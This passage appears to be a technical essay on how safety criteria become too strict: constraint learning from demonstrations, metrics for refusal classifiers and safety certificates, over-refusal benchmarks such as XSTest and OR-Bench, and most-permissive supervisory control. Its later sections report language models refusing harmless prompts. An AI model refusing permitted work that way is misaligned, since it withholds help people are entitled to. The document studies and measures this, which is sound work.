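Demonstrations of other tasks can show that an action unused in one task is harmless. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, note that constraints learned from demonstrations typically forbid everything the expert did not do. To counter this, they use demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

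A program that learns constraints only from demonstrations of sandwich-making might forbid opening the dishwasher, because no one opens it in that task. A demonstration of clearing the table corrects this, because the expert opens the dishwasher to load the plates. The program still forbids throwing plates into the sink, because no expert does it even though it would save time.

The benefit depends on how much the tasks differ. If each task used a random fifth of all harmless actions, 33% of those actions would still be missing from the record after five tasks and 11% after ten. Real tasks have more in common than that, so the record would fill in more slowly. The constraint also has to apply to every task. If a robot may use bleach on the floor but not near food, a program that pools the two tasks without recording which task each demonstration came from will learn that bleach is always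 allowed.

A learner can also build constraints up from behaviour that is known to be safe. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that a policy's expected cost is linear in how often it visits each state-action pair. Suppose one safe delivery robot spends 4 minutes a day in a crowded corridor and 6 near a stairwell, and another spends 8 and 1. A robot that tosses a coin each morning and copies one of them for the day will average 6 minutes in the corridor and 3.5 near the stairwell. If both original robots keep their average cost within the same budget, this one does too, and we can conclude that without knowing the costs or the budget.

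Lindner and colleagues use this property to construct a set of safe behaviours from mixtures of demonstrated ones. The demonstrators have to be safe but not efficient, and the program doesn't need to know their goals. It must mix whole policies, because averaging two routes that pass a lake on opposite sides would send a robot into the water. With few demonstrations the safe set is small, so the method starts out over-conservative and becomes more permissive as it receives more demonstrations.

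### Touching the constraint

Demonstrations are most informative when they come right up to the limit. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, prove that a program can recover a linear constraint exactly if it knows enough of the states where a demonstrator touched the constraint's boundary. On a flat floor, for example, two different points of contact are enough to locate a straight wall.

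Usually the points of contact with the constraint aren't given, so the program infers them from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem under mild assumptions. Suppose a driver holds a steady 50 km/h although going faster would earn more reward. If the driver is optimal, a constraint must be limiting the speed. In the conditions, a multiplier λ measures how strongly the constraint opposes the reward for going faster. It can't be negative, and it must be zero wherever the driver isn't touching the constraint.

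Papadimitriou and Li search for the constraints under which the demonstrations come closest to meeting these conditions. In a two-dimensional navigation task with ten demonstrations, their method recovered most of the allowed region. An earlier method missed most of that region because it allowed only rectangles around the demonstrated paths, yet it wrongly allowed about as much of the forbidden region as theirs did. Papadimitriou and Li warn that the result can be inaccurate if the demonstrators never touch the constraint.

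### Counterfactuals that would have earned more

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, combine these conditions with simulated alternatives to what the expert did. Their constraint is a neural network ĉ that forbids a state if its output there is above zero. On the expert's data, the training loss adds up four penalties:

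- **Stationarity:** the reward's pull and the constraint's push do not balance.
- **Feasibility:** ĉ is above zero at a state the expert visited.
- **Slackness:** λĉ is far from zero, so the constraint pushes back where the expert isn't touching it.
- **Activity:** |ĉ| is large.

Without the activity term, the network could make ĉ strongly negative on all the expert's data, which would leave the constraint slack everywhere. With the researchers' settings, an output of −10 at every expert state incurs no feasibility penalty and a slackness penalty of about 0.00002, while the activity term adds a penalty of 1. As a side effect, the activity term pulls ĉ towards zero even at states that are far from any danger. When the researchers removed it from a simplified version of the method, the learned constraint became more permissive on all five of their robot tasks.

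The expert's data are all safe, so they contain little information about what is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues therefore first use the demonstrations to train a model of how the robot moves. They then take 24-step stretches of the expert's record, make 64 randomly altered versions of the actions in each, and simulate the results. They keep the versions that would have earned more reward than the expert's actions, and train ĉ to be positive on average along them.

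The score for each version includes an estimate of what the robot could still earn after the 24 steps. Without this, a car that sped into a dead end would seem to have done better than the expert.

A lemma shows why a higher score is evidence of danger. If the expert is optimal among all allowed trajectories, the model of the robot's motion is exact, and the estimate of later reward is the most that any allowed continuation could earn, then an altered version that scores higher than the expert must break the constraint at some step.

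To prove this, suppose it doesn't break the constraint at any of the 24 steps. If no allowed continuation exists from where it ends, its score is minus infinity, so it can't be higher than the expert's. If one does exist, the 24 steps followed by the best continuation form an allowed trajectory that earns more than the expert's, which contradicts the assumption that the expert is optimal.

The lemma proves only that at least one step in a selected stretch is forbidden, but training pushes ĉ to forbid every state in the stretch. Zhang and colleagues checked the selected stretches against the true constraints. On every task, at least 92% of the stretches contained a violation, so the selection works well even though the model and the estimate are imperfect. The share of individual states that were actually forbidden ranged from 75% to 100% across tasks, so on some tasks up to a quarter of the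 states ĉ is pushed to forbid are safe.

### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

In four simulated mazes, the researchers measured overlap, the area in both the predicted and the true unsafe region divided by the area in either. Their method averaged 0.707. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from a second dataset that could include violations, averaged 0.425. To put the methods on the same scale, the researchers marked the worst-scoring 15% of each map as unsafe, so overlap measures how well each method located the unsafe region, but not how much it would have forbidden using its own threshold.

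When a planner used the learned maps to navigate the mazes, the new method spent 4% to 9% of the time in unsafe areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. It reached the goal about as often as ICSDICE in the Wide and Zigzag mazes. A third method, IQ-Learn, which copies the expert's behaviour without learning a constraint, spent only 0.1% of the time in unsafe areas in the Wide maze, but it reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points.

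The robot tasks test the method with its own threshold. The table shows what share of the steps in a separate dataset each version of the constraint allows.

| Task | Really safe | Counterfactuals only | Optimality conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Four-legged robot, joint-speed limit | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
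| Two-legged runner, position limit | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

The network forbids every step when it is trained on counterfactuals alone, because its loss never rewards it for allowing one. This version still ranked unsafe states above safe ones better than any other, so it had learned a lot about which states are more dangerous but not the threshold for forbidding them. Training on the optimality conditions alone usually makes the network allow too much. Combining the two comes closest to the truth overall, though the result is too strict on all five tasks. For the hopper, it allows 24% of steps when 45% are safe, so it must reject at least 47% of the safe ones.

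The researchers then trained each robot on a mixed-quality dataset, leaving out the steps the learned constraint forbade. Each cell in the next table gives the number of violations in 1,000 steps, followed by the reward.

| Task | ICSDICE | IQ-Learn | Counterfactuals only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 87.5; 1,257 | 6.3; 65 | 16.6; 246 | 2.8; 1,130 |
| Four-legged robot, joint-speed limit | 82.3; 2,265 | 145.3; 258 | 163.4; 276 | 15.3; 2,449 |
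| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 110.6; 420 | 134.1; 269 | 2.1; 112 | 17.6; 454 |

The full method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five tasks and earned more reward on two of them. On the runner and the walker, the counterfactuals-only version had no violations, but its rewards were −3 and −6. The full method earned 2,338 and 410 on these tasks, with 54 and 74 violations, so ranking the two versions by violations alone would put the useless one first.

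Forbidding everything did not make the robots reliably safe. On the joint-speed task, the counterfactuals-only version had more violations than any other method in the table. A robot has nothing to learn from if the constraint rejects every step, and an untrained robot can still move its legs too fast.

### When the demonstrator is not optimal

The counterfactual argument depends on the expert being optimal. If the careful driver takes the 12-minute route out of habit, the 10-minute route is better, but the method will infer that it has a hidden danger. The learned constraint then forbids the improvements that would let the program outperform the expert.

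The maximum-entropy model can allow for random mistakes by multiplying the reward by a factor β, which is smaller for a less careful demonstrator. With β = 1, a driver who was free to use the 10-minute route would take it on 88% of trips, so even one trip by another route is fairly strong evidence that the driver wasn't free to use it. With β = 0.1, the driver would take it on only 21% of trips, and it would take about nine trips in a row by other routes to give equally strong evidence. More trips therefore help distinguish a constraint from random mistakes, but not from a habit, because a driver with a habit makes the same choice every time.

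Zhang and colleagues' simplest experiment suggests that imperfect demonstrations can make a learned constraint too strict. The program was given the form of the constraint, a line the robot must not cross, and had to estimate the line's position from one demonstration. The true position was −3. The estimate was −2.98 for the two-legged runner and −2.05 for the four-legged robot, whose demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well. The second estimate forbids a strip of safe ground almost one unit wide. Small deviations can be harmless, however, as Papadimitriou and Li's method still recovered the constraints well when a simulated robot arm followed its planned path only approximately.

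A known limit on the expert's mistakes also helps. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) presents an algorithm for demonstrators who fall short of the optimum by no more than a known amount. If the driver's habits never add more than three minutes to a trip, the program can ignore any alternative that saves less than that. It will then also miss real dangers that the driver can avoid with a detour of under three minutes.

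Demonstrators who break the constraint cause the opposite error. Under the likelihood above, a single trip along the hard shoulder rules out every constraint that forbids driving there. Neural networks tolerate some violations, but the 2022 benchmark found that they also learn weaker constraints from bad data. As the share of demonstrations containing violations rose from 20% to 50% and then 80%, the trained robots broke the true constraint more often and earned less reward before doing so. Removing the bad demonstrations would solve this, but they are hard to recognise when nobody has written the constraint down.

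## How to measure whether a criterion still means something

Because a violation count can rank a useless criterion first, an auditor also needs to measure whether a criterion does better than a trivial rule, how much it allows, and whether its verdicts depend on what makes a case dangerous. Each of these measurements can also give a bad criterion a good score, so the auditor has to know how each one fails.

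### Does the criterion beat a trivial one?

A test score means little until we know what a trivial rule would score on the same test. A trivial refusal criterion refuses everything, a trivial certificate has an empty safe set, and a trivial agent does nothing.

Blanket refusal gets a perfect score if the test counts only how many harmful requests a model refuses. The F1 score looks like an improvement because false blocks lower it. If H is the number of harmful requests refused,

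F1 = 2H / (2H + misses + false blocks).

If a share p of the test requests is harmful, blanket refusal has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p). On a test with 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, that is 94.7%. A filter that misses 15% of the harmful requests and blocks 5% of the harmless ones scores only 91.6%. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a classifier gives every example the same score, and so has learned nothing, labelling every example positive maximises its expected F1.

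Balanced accuracy avoids this problem:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false-block rate)/2.

Blanket refusal scores 50% on every test, and so, on average, does refusing at random. The filter above scores 90%.

The choice of score can change which method looks better. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PreSafe, which trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. The paper tested PreSafe on 500 ordinary instructions and 313 harmful requests. A model that refused every request would have had an F1 of 55.6% on this test, higher than 4 of the 24 models in the comparison. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with balanced accuracy calculated from the refusal rates.

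| Training | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 100% | 100% | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| SafeChain (earlier method) | 11.0% | 40.7% | 51.4% | 64.9% |
| R2D (earlier method) | 71.8% | 98.5% | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Original model | 11.8% | 73.6% | 76.5% | 80.9% |
| PreSafe | 10.8% | 95.5% | 89.8% | 92.4% |

By F1, R2D is well ahead of SafeChain, although it refuses most ordinary instructions. By balanced accuracy, SafeChain is slightly ahead.

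Balanced accuracy has its own weakness, which is that it gives the two error rates equal weight. In the threshold example, k was the harm weight times the odds that a request is harmful. Refusing everything costs 1 and allowing everything costs k, so a criterion beats both only if

k × miss rate + false-block rate < the smaller of k and 1.

PreSafe's loss is about 0.15 when k is 1 but 4.6 when k is 100, and at that higher value it is worse than blanket refusal. An auditor therefore has to state a value of k before calling a criterion better than a trivial rule such as blanket refusal. When false blocks are already rare, reducing them further hardly changes balanced accuracy. Cutting the false-block rate from 0.4% to 0.1% spares three-quarters of the people who were wrongly blocked, but raises balanced accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points.

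An agent that does nothing can also score well. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the scoring program mainly checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. In some tasks the agent should deny a refund, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passes 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, so a score of 40% on the airline tasks is barely better than doing nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) still found 5 of 115 retail tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

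When researchers compare methods on safety and reward, they can require the best method on one measure to meet a minimum on the other. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which compares methods for training robots safely, marks a method as the safest only if it also earns positive reward, and as the highest-reward method only if its safety probability is at least 50%.

A certificate's false-unsafe rate, the share of rejected states from which the system in fact stays safe, can fail to reveal an empty safe set. In the comparison in *VertexCBF*, one method certified no states for the trunk of a four-legged robot and had a false-unsafe rate of 0%. The paper's own method certified about 7% of the states, almost all correctly, and had a rate of 3%.

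This happens because the test steers the robot with the policy that the certificate itself prescribes. A useless certificate can prescribe a policy that fails from every state, and then every rejection looks correct. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that a low false-unsafe rate does not show that a safe set is close to the largest possible. It therefore also reports the effective safe volume, which exposed both the empty and the false safe sets in the earlier drone and pendulum comparison:

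effective safe volume = (share of states certified) × (1 − false-safe rate),

where the false-safe rate is the share of certified states that lead to a violation.

### How much of the safe region does it allow?

When the true safe set is known, an auditor can sample states at random and estimate how it compares with the certified set.

- **Coverage** is the volume in both sets divided by the volume of the true set. It measures permissiveness.
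- **The false-safe rate** is the certified volume outside the true set divided by the whole certified volume.
- **Intersection over union** is the volume in both sets divided by the volume in either.

*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses intersection over union, which falls with both kinds of error but doesn't show which one occurred. Suppose the true safe set has a volume of 10. A certified set of 8 that lies inside it scores 0.8, and so does a certified set of 12.5 that contains it. The smaller set is somewhat over-conservative, while a fifth of the larger one consists of states that lead to a crash. The auditor should therefore report coverage and the false-safe rate separately.

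The reference set is usually an estimate too, and its errors can make a good certificate look bad. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) labels a vehicle's state safe if at least one of a list of emergency manoeuvres avoids the obstacle. Of the states not already in collision, 6.53% were labelled unsafe when the list had one manoeuvre and 2.61% when it had eighteen. A perfect certificate would have looked too permissive against the one-manoeuvre reference, because it would have allowed states that the reference wrongly labelled unsafe.

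A reference can also understate the unsafe region. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) computed an unsafe region on grids of different fineness, and the coarsest grid captured only 51% of the region found on the finest. A perfect certificate would have seemed over-conservative when compared with the coarsest grid. An auditor can check for errors in both directions by refining the reference until it stops changing.

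The volume of states a certificate covers can be misleading when a system has many state variables. Suppose a drone has 12 state variables and spends 99% of its flight with all of them in the middle half of their ranges. A certificate for exactly that region allows 99% of real flight but covers only 0.5¹², or 0.02%, of all states. A certificate for every other state would ground the drone, despite covering 99.98% of the volume. Most of that volume is states with at least one variable near an extreme, which the drone seldom visits.

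A better measure weights each state by how much it matters:

weighted coverage = (weight of the safe states it certifies) / (weight of all safe states).

The simplest approach is to weight each state by how often it occurs in the drone's work, which an auditor can estimate by sampling from flight records instead of uniformly. Records made with the filter on contain mostly states that the filter allows, but simulated flights without the filter avoid this bias. The auditor should also give extra weight to rare states that matter, such as those just after a strong gust, when the drone needs room to recover.

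### How often does it override the controller, and at what cost?

The intervention rate requires no reference set. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines it as

intervention rate = probability that the controller's command is outside the allowed set,

averaged over the states that the system visits with the filter running. A high rate shows that the filter and the controller disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

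*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) describes a case where the controller was wrong. A pilot shared control with an automatic assistant, and the researchers introduced faults into the assistance. The safety filter was active between 67% and 100% of the time. Without the filter, the faults made tracking errors 8% to 77% worse than when the pilot flew alone, while with it, errors stayed within 14% of the pilot's own. A low intervention rate can be misleading too, because a controller trained behind a very strict filter may learn to sit still, which leaves the filter nothing to override.

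To check whether an override was necessary, an auditor can simulate the rejected command and look for a safe way to continue. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* lets its filter override a command only if a randomly drawn continuation would be safe with a probability of at most ε. The auditor's result depends on how many continuations they try. If 1% of all possible continuations are safe, 100 random attempts will all fail about 37% of the time, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the override was necessary.

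Overrides matter mainly because they can stop the system from doing its work, so the auditor should also measure that effect directly. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) had a planner steer a simulated ball through a maze with a block in it. The planner worked from an encoding, a list of numbers that a neural network computed from camera images and the ball's position and speed. Each safety filter they tested checked the planner's actions and braked if it rejected one. The researchers set every filter's threshold so that it should accept about 2% of the dangerous actions.

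| What the filter used | Safe actions refused, random data | Episodes with braking | Goals reached | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | none | 72% | 48% |
| Exact positions | 25.9% | 50% | 74% | 3% |
| Planner's encoding | 30.2% | 79% | 39% | 4% |
| Planner's encoding, trained with safety labels | 31.8% | 81% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoding | 19.4% | 57% | 72% | 7% |

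The filters had the same target miss rate but very different effects on the planner. The second column is a poor guide to these effects because it measures refusals of random actions, and a planner doesn't choose its actions at random. The filter with exact positions refused almost as many safe actions as the one with the planner's encoding, yet the ball reached its goal nearly twice as often with exact positions. Even that filter braked in half of the episodes, so frequent braking did not mean the filter was too strict. The results come from one maze, and only 109 episodes had a goal that the ball could reach.

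### Does it respond to what makes a case dangerous?

A contrast pair is two cases that are as alike as possible, except that only one is harmful. A criterion's score is the share of pairs in which it forbids the harmful case and allows the harmless one. A criterion that always gives the same verdict scores zero. One that forbids each case at random with probability q scores q(1 − q) on average, which is never more than 25%. Like the damaged files that exposed weak gates, contrast pairs test a fixed criterion by changing the case.

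Mootz and colleagues built 600 such pairs for the maze. The ball, its speed and the proposed action were the same in both scenes, but the block was in a different place, so the action caused a collision in only one. With the planner's encoding, the filter separated none of the pairs. It rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The block was visible in the camera images, but the encoding had discarded it. Training with safety labels raised the share of pairs separated to only 10%, while a separate safety encoding reached 86%.

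The overall miss rate hid this failure. The filter with the planner's encoding accepted 1.8% of all dangerous actions, as intended, but 15.3% of those that were dangerous because of the block. The overall rate was low because walls caused most of the danger, and the filter could detect that danger from the ball's position.

Mootz and colleagues also measured how much caution an encoding forces on a filter. They grouped similar encodings and actions into cells and counted the safe actions that shared a cell with a dangerous one. A filter that gives one verdict per cell must refuse all of these safe actions to catch every dangerous action in the data. They made up 96% to 97% of the safe actions with the planner's encoding and 44% to 46% with the separate encoding.

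These percentages depend on the size of the cells. Doubling the number of cells lowered the 44% to 46% figure to 37%, and giving every action its own cell would lower it to zero. A trained classifier can also tell cases apart within a cell, so the percentages are useful for comparing encodings but don't predict how much a real filter will refuse.

### From XSTest to multi-turn tests

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) applied contrast pairs to language models in *XSTEST*. They wrote 250 harmless prompts of ten types, such as figures of speech and questions about history, and made small changes to turn them into 200 harmful ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model without a system prompt refused almost none of the harmless prompts,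 but also complied with most of the harmful ones.

As the researchers point out, a model can pass such a test without being well calibrated, though failing it does reveal a weakness. A contrast pair tests only the change its writer chose to make. If the harmful prompts all mentioned a person and the harmless ones never did, a model could pass by checking only whether a prompt mentions a person.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) write in *OR-Bench* that XSTest had become too easy. They had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each as several harmless ones, then kept the rewrites that at least two of three other models judged safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. They made a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused, and added 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything.

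Automatic labelling on this scale leaves some errors. In a check against expert labels, the three judges together labelled 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewrites were harmful, which they consider an overestimate, 1.8% of the final set would be harmful. That would be about 1,450 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. Because the hard subset is made up of prompts that models refuse, these errors could be concentrated in it, and a model would then lose points for correctly refusing harmful requests.

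Cui and colleagues found that models that refused harmful prompts more often also refused harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. A May 2026 audit of 21 models by Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and unsafe responses. These results are less contradictory than they look because they measured different things. Cui and colleagues compared two refusal rates, which will both be high for any model that refuses readily. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a harmless answer to a harmful prompt as safe, so a model could do well on their measure without refusing. The two studies also tested different models.

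The 2026 audit shows how much a refusal rate depends on the prompts. Airavata-7B had a 40.7% refusal rate on OR-Bench but refused only 1.6% of the harmless prompts on XSTest. However, the audit seems to have calculated its XSTest rates by dividing by all 450 prompts in the test instead of the 250 harmless ones. Every rate corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 450, but most don't correspond to a whole number out of 250. If so, the true rates are 1.8 times as high, which would still leave Airavata below 3%.

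In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (October 2025), Yuan, Nie and colleagues added tests of longer conversations. They first tested four models on 340 harmless single prompts. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused about 4%, and Qwen2-VL-7B about 27%. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen, but its results by prompt type average 27.4%.) They then wrote 30 scenarios, such as a game or an ethics course, each with 20 prompts that are harmless within the scenario. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the prompts in the first five turns and 56% over all twenty, which implies about 51% in the last fifteen.

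The test itself may cause part of this decline. The model received the description of the scenario only on the first turn. After that, it saw the new prompt and up to four of its own latest responses. By the tenth turn, a model might be unable to tell that a question about suffocating somebody belonged to a story about magic, so a refusal could be reasonable.

People also disagree about the right label when the model has the context. The researchers consider the first prompt in the magic scenario harmless, although it is a question about how to suffocate somebody without being detected. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a company may reasonably refuse some requests set in fiction, because people use fictional settings to get around safeguards. The two tests also grade some responses differently. XSTest can count a reply that the model doesn't know Harry Potter's passport number as full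 compliance, while the 2025 test counts it as a partial refusal.

Researchers also introduce mistakes when they reuse prompts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined a test built partly from XSTest and found that the test's answer key listed a refusal as the better response to "How do I beat my wife in checkers?"

### What these measurements miss

Large systems have no reference set, so *VertexCBF* compares its certificates with the true safe set only for the seven of its 15 systems that have at most four state variables. A refusal rate likewise describes only the prompts it was measured on.

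Developers also react to published tests. After Röttger and colleagues circulated an early version of their results, Meta removed Llama 2's standing instructions, and full refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 38% to 14%. This was a real improvement, but a developer could instead train a model on the test prompts or close copies of them. A low refusal rate would then show only that the model had learned those prompts. An auditor can check for this by writing new prompts of the same types and comparing the model's refusal rates on the new and published prompts.

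Automatic methods can miscount refusals. Röttger and colleagues' phrase-matching program classified a GPT-4 response as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". The program gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on harmless prompts, while human readers found 8.4%, including partial refusals. Language models also mislabel responses when used as judges. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 responses that an automatic judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a real answer. The errors were concentrated in a few models. For one of them, correcting the labels reduced the loss attributed to safety training from 20.5 to 1.9 percentage points.

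A model can also refuse less without becoming more helpful, as happened with the models that learned to give short answers when training penalised refusals. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) notes about its own results that a lower refusal rate does not establish that answers are more complete or more helpful. An auditor can check whether they are by having people compare them with the answers of a less restricted model.

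An average refusal rate can hide which groups a criterion blocks most often. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of a set of harmless prompts about different social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Another Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Comparisons of refusal rates between groups must account for differences in the mix of prompts about each group. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about one group are harmful and only 20% of those about another are, the model will refuse 74% of prompts about the first group and 26% of prompts about the second, even though it treats the groups alike. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculate each group's rate as if all groups had the same mix of prompts.

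### An audit of one classifier

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot uses a classifier to block requests for help making poisonous gases. The developer reports an F1 of 96% on a test with 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them.

The auditor asks for the counts and learns that the classifier caught 873 of the harmful requests and blocked 40 of the harmless ones. This gives an F1 of 96.3%, but blocking every request would have given 94.7%. The balanced accuracy is 78.5%, so the classifier does distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, though less well than one might think from the developer's F1.

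The auditor then takes 10,000 consecutive requests from real customers. The classifier blocked 240 of them, and human readers judge only four of these harmful. The false-block rate is therefore about 2.4%, far below the 40% on the test, because few customers write requests that resemble harmful ones. The readers also check 1,000 of the allowed requests and find nothing harmful, but this sample is too small to rule out a high miss rate. Up to about 0.3% of the allowed requests could still be harmful, which would be 29 misses compared with four catches. The developer's test gives a miss rate of 3%, but only for the kinds of harmful request it contains.

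Next, the auditor groups the false blocks by type of customer. Professional cleaners sent 400 of the harmless requests, and the classifier blocked 120 of them, or 30%. It blocked 1.2% of the harmless requests from everyone else.

To find out why, the auditor writes 200 contrast pairs, each with a harmless request and a similar harmful one. In one pair, the harmless request asks which products are dangerous to mix with bleach, and the harmful one asks which product to mix with bleach to poison somebody. The classifier allows only the harmless request in 84 pairs, blocks both requests in 108, allows both in 6 and allows only the harmful request in 2. In the 108 pairs where it blocked both, the auditor replaces the chemical's name with a brand name. The classifier now allows 95 of the harmless requests and 61 of the harmful ones.

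The classifier is therefore relying heavily on chemical names. That makes it too strict for cleaners, who use those names every day, and too weak against a poisoner who uses a brand name. Moving the threshold would reduce one error and increase the other. The auditor recommends retraining on pairs that differ only in purpose, with both chemical and brand names, and reporting the cleaners' false-block rate separately. If the developer trains on the auditor's 200 pairs, the next audit will need new ones.

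## Rules that require a criterion to allow as much as it safely can

An audit can show that a criterion allows too little only after somebody has built the criterion. Designers can instead require from the start the most permissive criterion that is still safe. Sometimes exactly one criterion fits that description, but when none does, the designer has to specify what kind of permissiveness matters.

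### Why a largest safe set exists

A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some available input leads to a state that is also in the set. Suppose A and B are control-invariant and neither contains a state that breaks a rule. Any state in their union belongs to A or B. If it belongs to A, some input keeps the system in A, and therefore in the union. The same holds for B, so the union is control-invariant too.

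The union of any number of control-invariant sets is also control-invariant, so the union of all of them is a control-invariant set that contains every other one. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) uses this argument to show that there is a unique largest set, and *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) gives the same result for systems with disturbances such as wind. The empty set adds nothing to the union, so a designer who asks for the largest set will get an empty one only if no state can be kept safe.

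The intersection of two control-invariant sets isn't always control-invariant. Suppose a robot can't stop on a landing and must roll into the left room or the right room, where it can stay. The landing and the left room together form a control-invariant set, and so do the landing and the right room. Their intersection is the landing alone, where the robot can't stay. So if a designer allows only the states that two valid certificates both approve, the resulting set may not be safe.

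Finding the largest set is harder than proving that it exists, especially for nonlinear systems with limited inputs, as *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. One method shrinks a set from the outside by computing the states from which a controller can avoid breaking a rule for one step, then for two, and so on. If it stops early, the result may include states that lead to a violation later. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) describes a growing sequence of control-invariant sets, so an engineer who stops early gets a set that is safe but too small.

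The same work describes searching for the largest set of a simple shape, such as a polytope, which has flat sides. The union of two convex polytopes usually isn't a convex polytope, so there may be no single safe polytope that contains all the others. The designer then needs a tie-breaker, such as volume. Neural networks of a fixed size have the same limitation.

### The most permissive supervisor

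Control engineers proved a parallel result for systems that move from event to event, such as factories. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham describe a supervisor that watches the events and can disable some of them, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. A set of event sequences is controllable if no uncontrollable event can take the system out of it. More exactly, whenever the events so far are the start of a sequence in the set and an uncontrollable event can come next, adding that event must also give the start of a sequence in the set.

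By the same argument as before, a union of controllable sets is controllable. If the events so far begin a sequence in the union, they begin a sequence in one of the original sets, and that set already allows for any uncontrollable event that could come next. Every specification therefore contains a largest controllable part, though it may be empty. A supervisor that enforces this part disables only the events it has to.

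Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that a supervisor could often satisfy the specification trivially by disabling every controllable event. Supervisory control theory therefore required the controlled behaviour to be as rich as possible.

Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The supervisor can lock every door except one of the cat's. Locking all the others meets both requirements, because both animals then stay where they started. The most permissive supervisor lets either animal leave first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its room and lets the cat use the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor keeps the cat shut in and lets the mouse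 use the three rooms from which it can return to its starting room.

To compute such a supervisor, an algorithm starts with every sequence the specification allows and removes any that an uncontrollable event could take outside the specification. After a removal, an uncontrollable event may take other sequences outside the remaining set, so the algorithm repeats the step until nothing changes. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, characterise the result as the largest set that the removal step leaves unchanged. The algorithm finishes in a manageable number of rounds, but the system may have too many states to handle. A factory with ten machines, each with five states, has almost ten million combined states.

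Engineers can reduce the work by building a supervisor for each requirement and allowing an event only if all of them do. But Ramadge and Wonham warn that the combination can block the system even if each supervisor alone would let it finish its tasks. For example, if one supervisor makes the red forklift wait for the blue one and another makes the blue one wait for the red one, all work stops, even though neither rule is too strict alone.

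A supervisor with more ways to intervene can allow more. Suppose a machine may overheat once it is running, and the supervisor can't disable overheating. A supervisor that can only disable events must never let the machine start, but one that can also force a shutdown before the machine overheats can let it run. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) proves that a most permissive supervisor still exists when supervisors can force events.

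### When no largest answer exists

Two robots wait at opposite ends of a corridor that is wide enough for one, with a door at each end. Either robot can safely enter, but not both. If the supervisor controlling the doors detects each robot's movement and can close the other door in time, it can leave both doors open until one robot enters. That rule is more permissive than always admitting the same robot.

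If the supervisor can't see the robots, or both can enter at the same instant, it has to keep one door closed. "Left door only" and "right door only" are both maximal rules, meaning that neither can allow anything more and stay safe. But neither includes the other, and their union allows a collision, so there is no largest safe rule.

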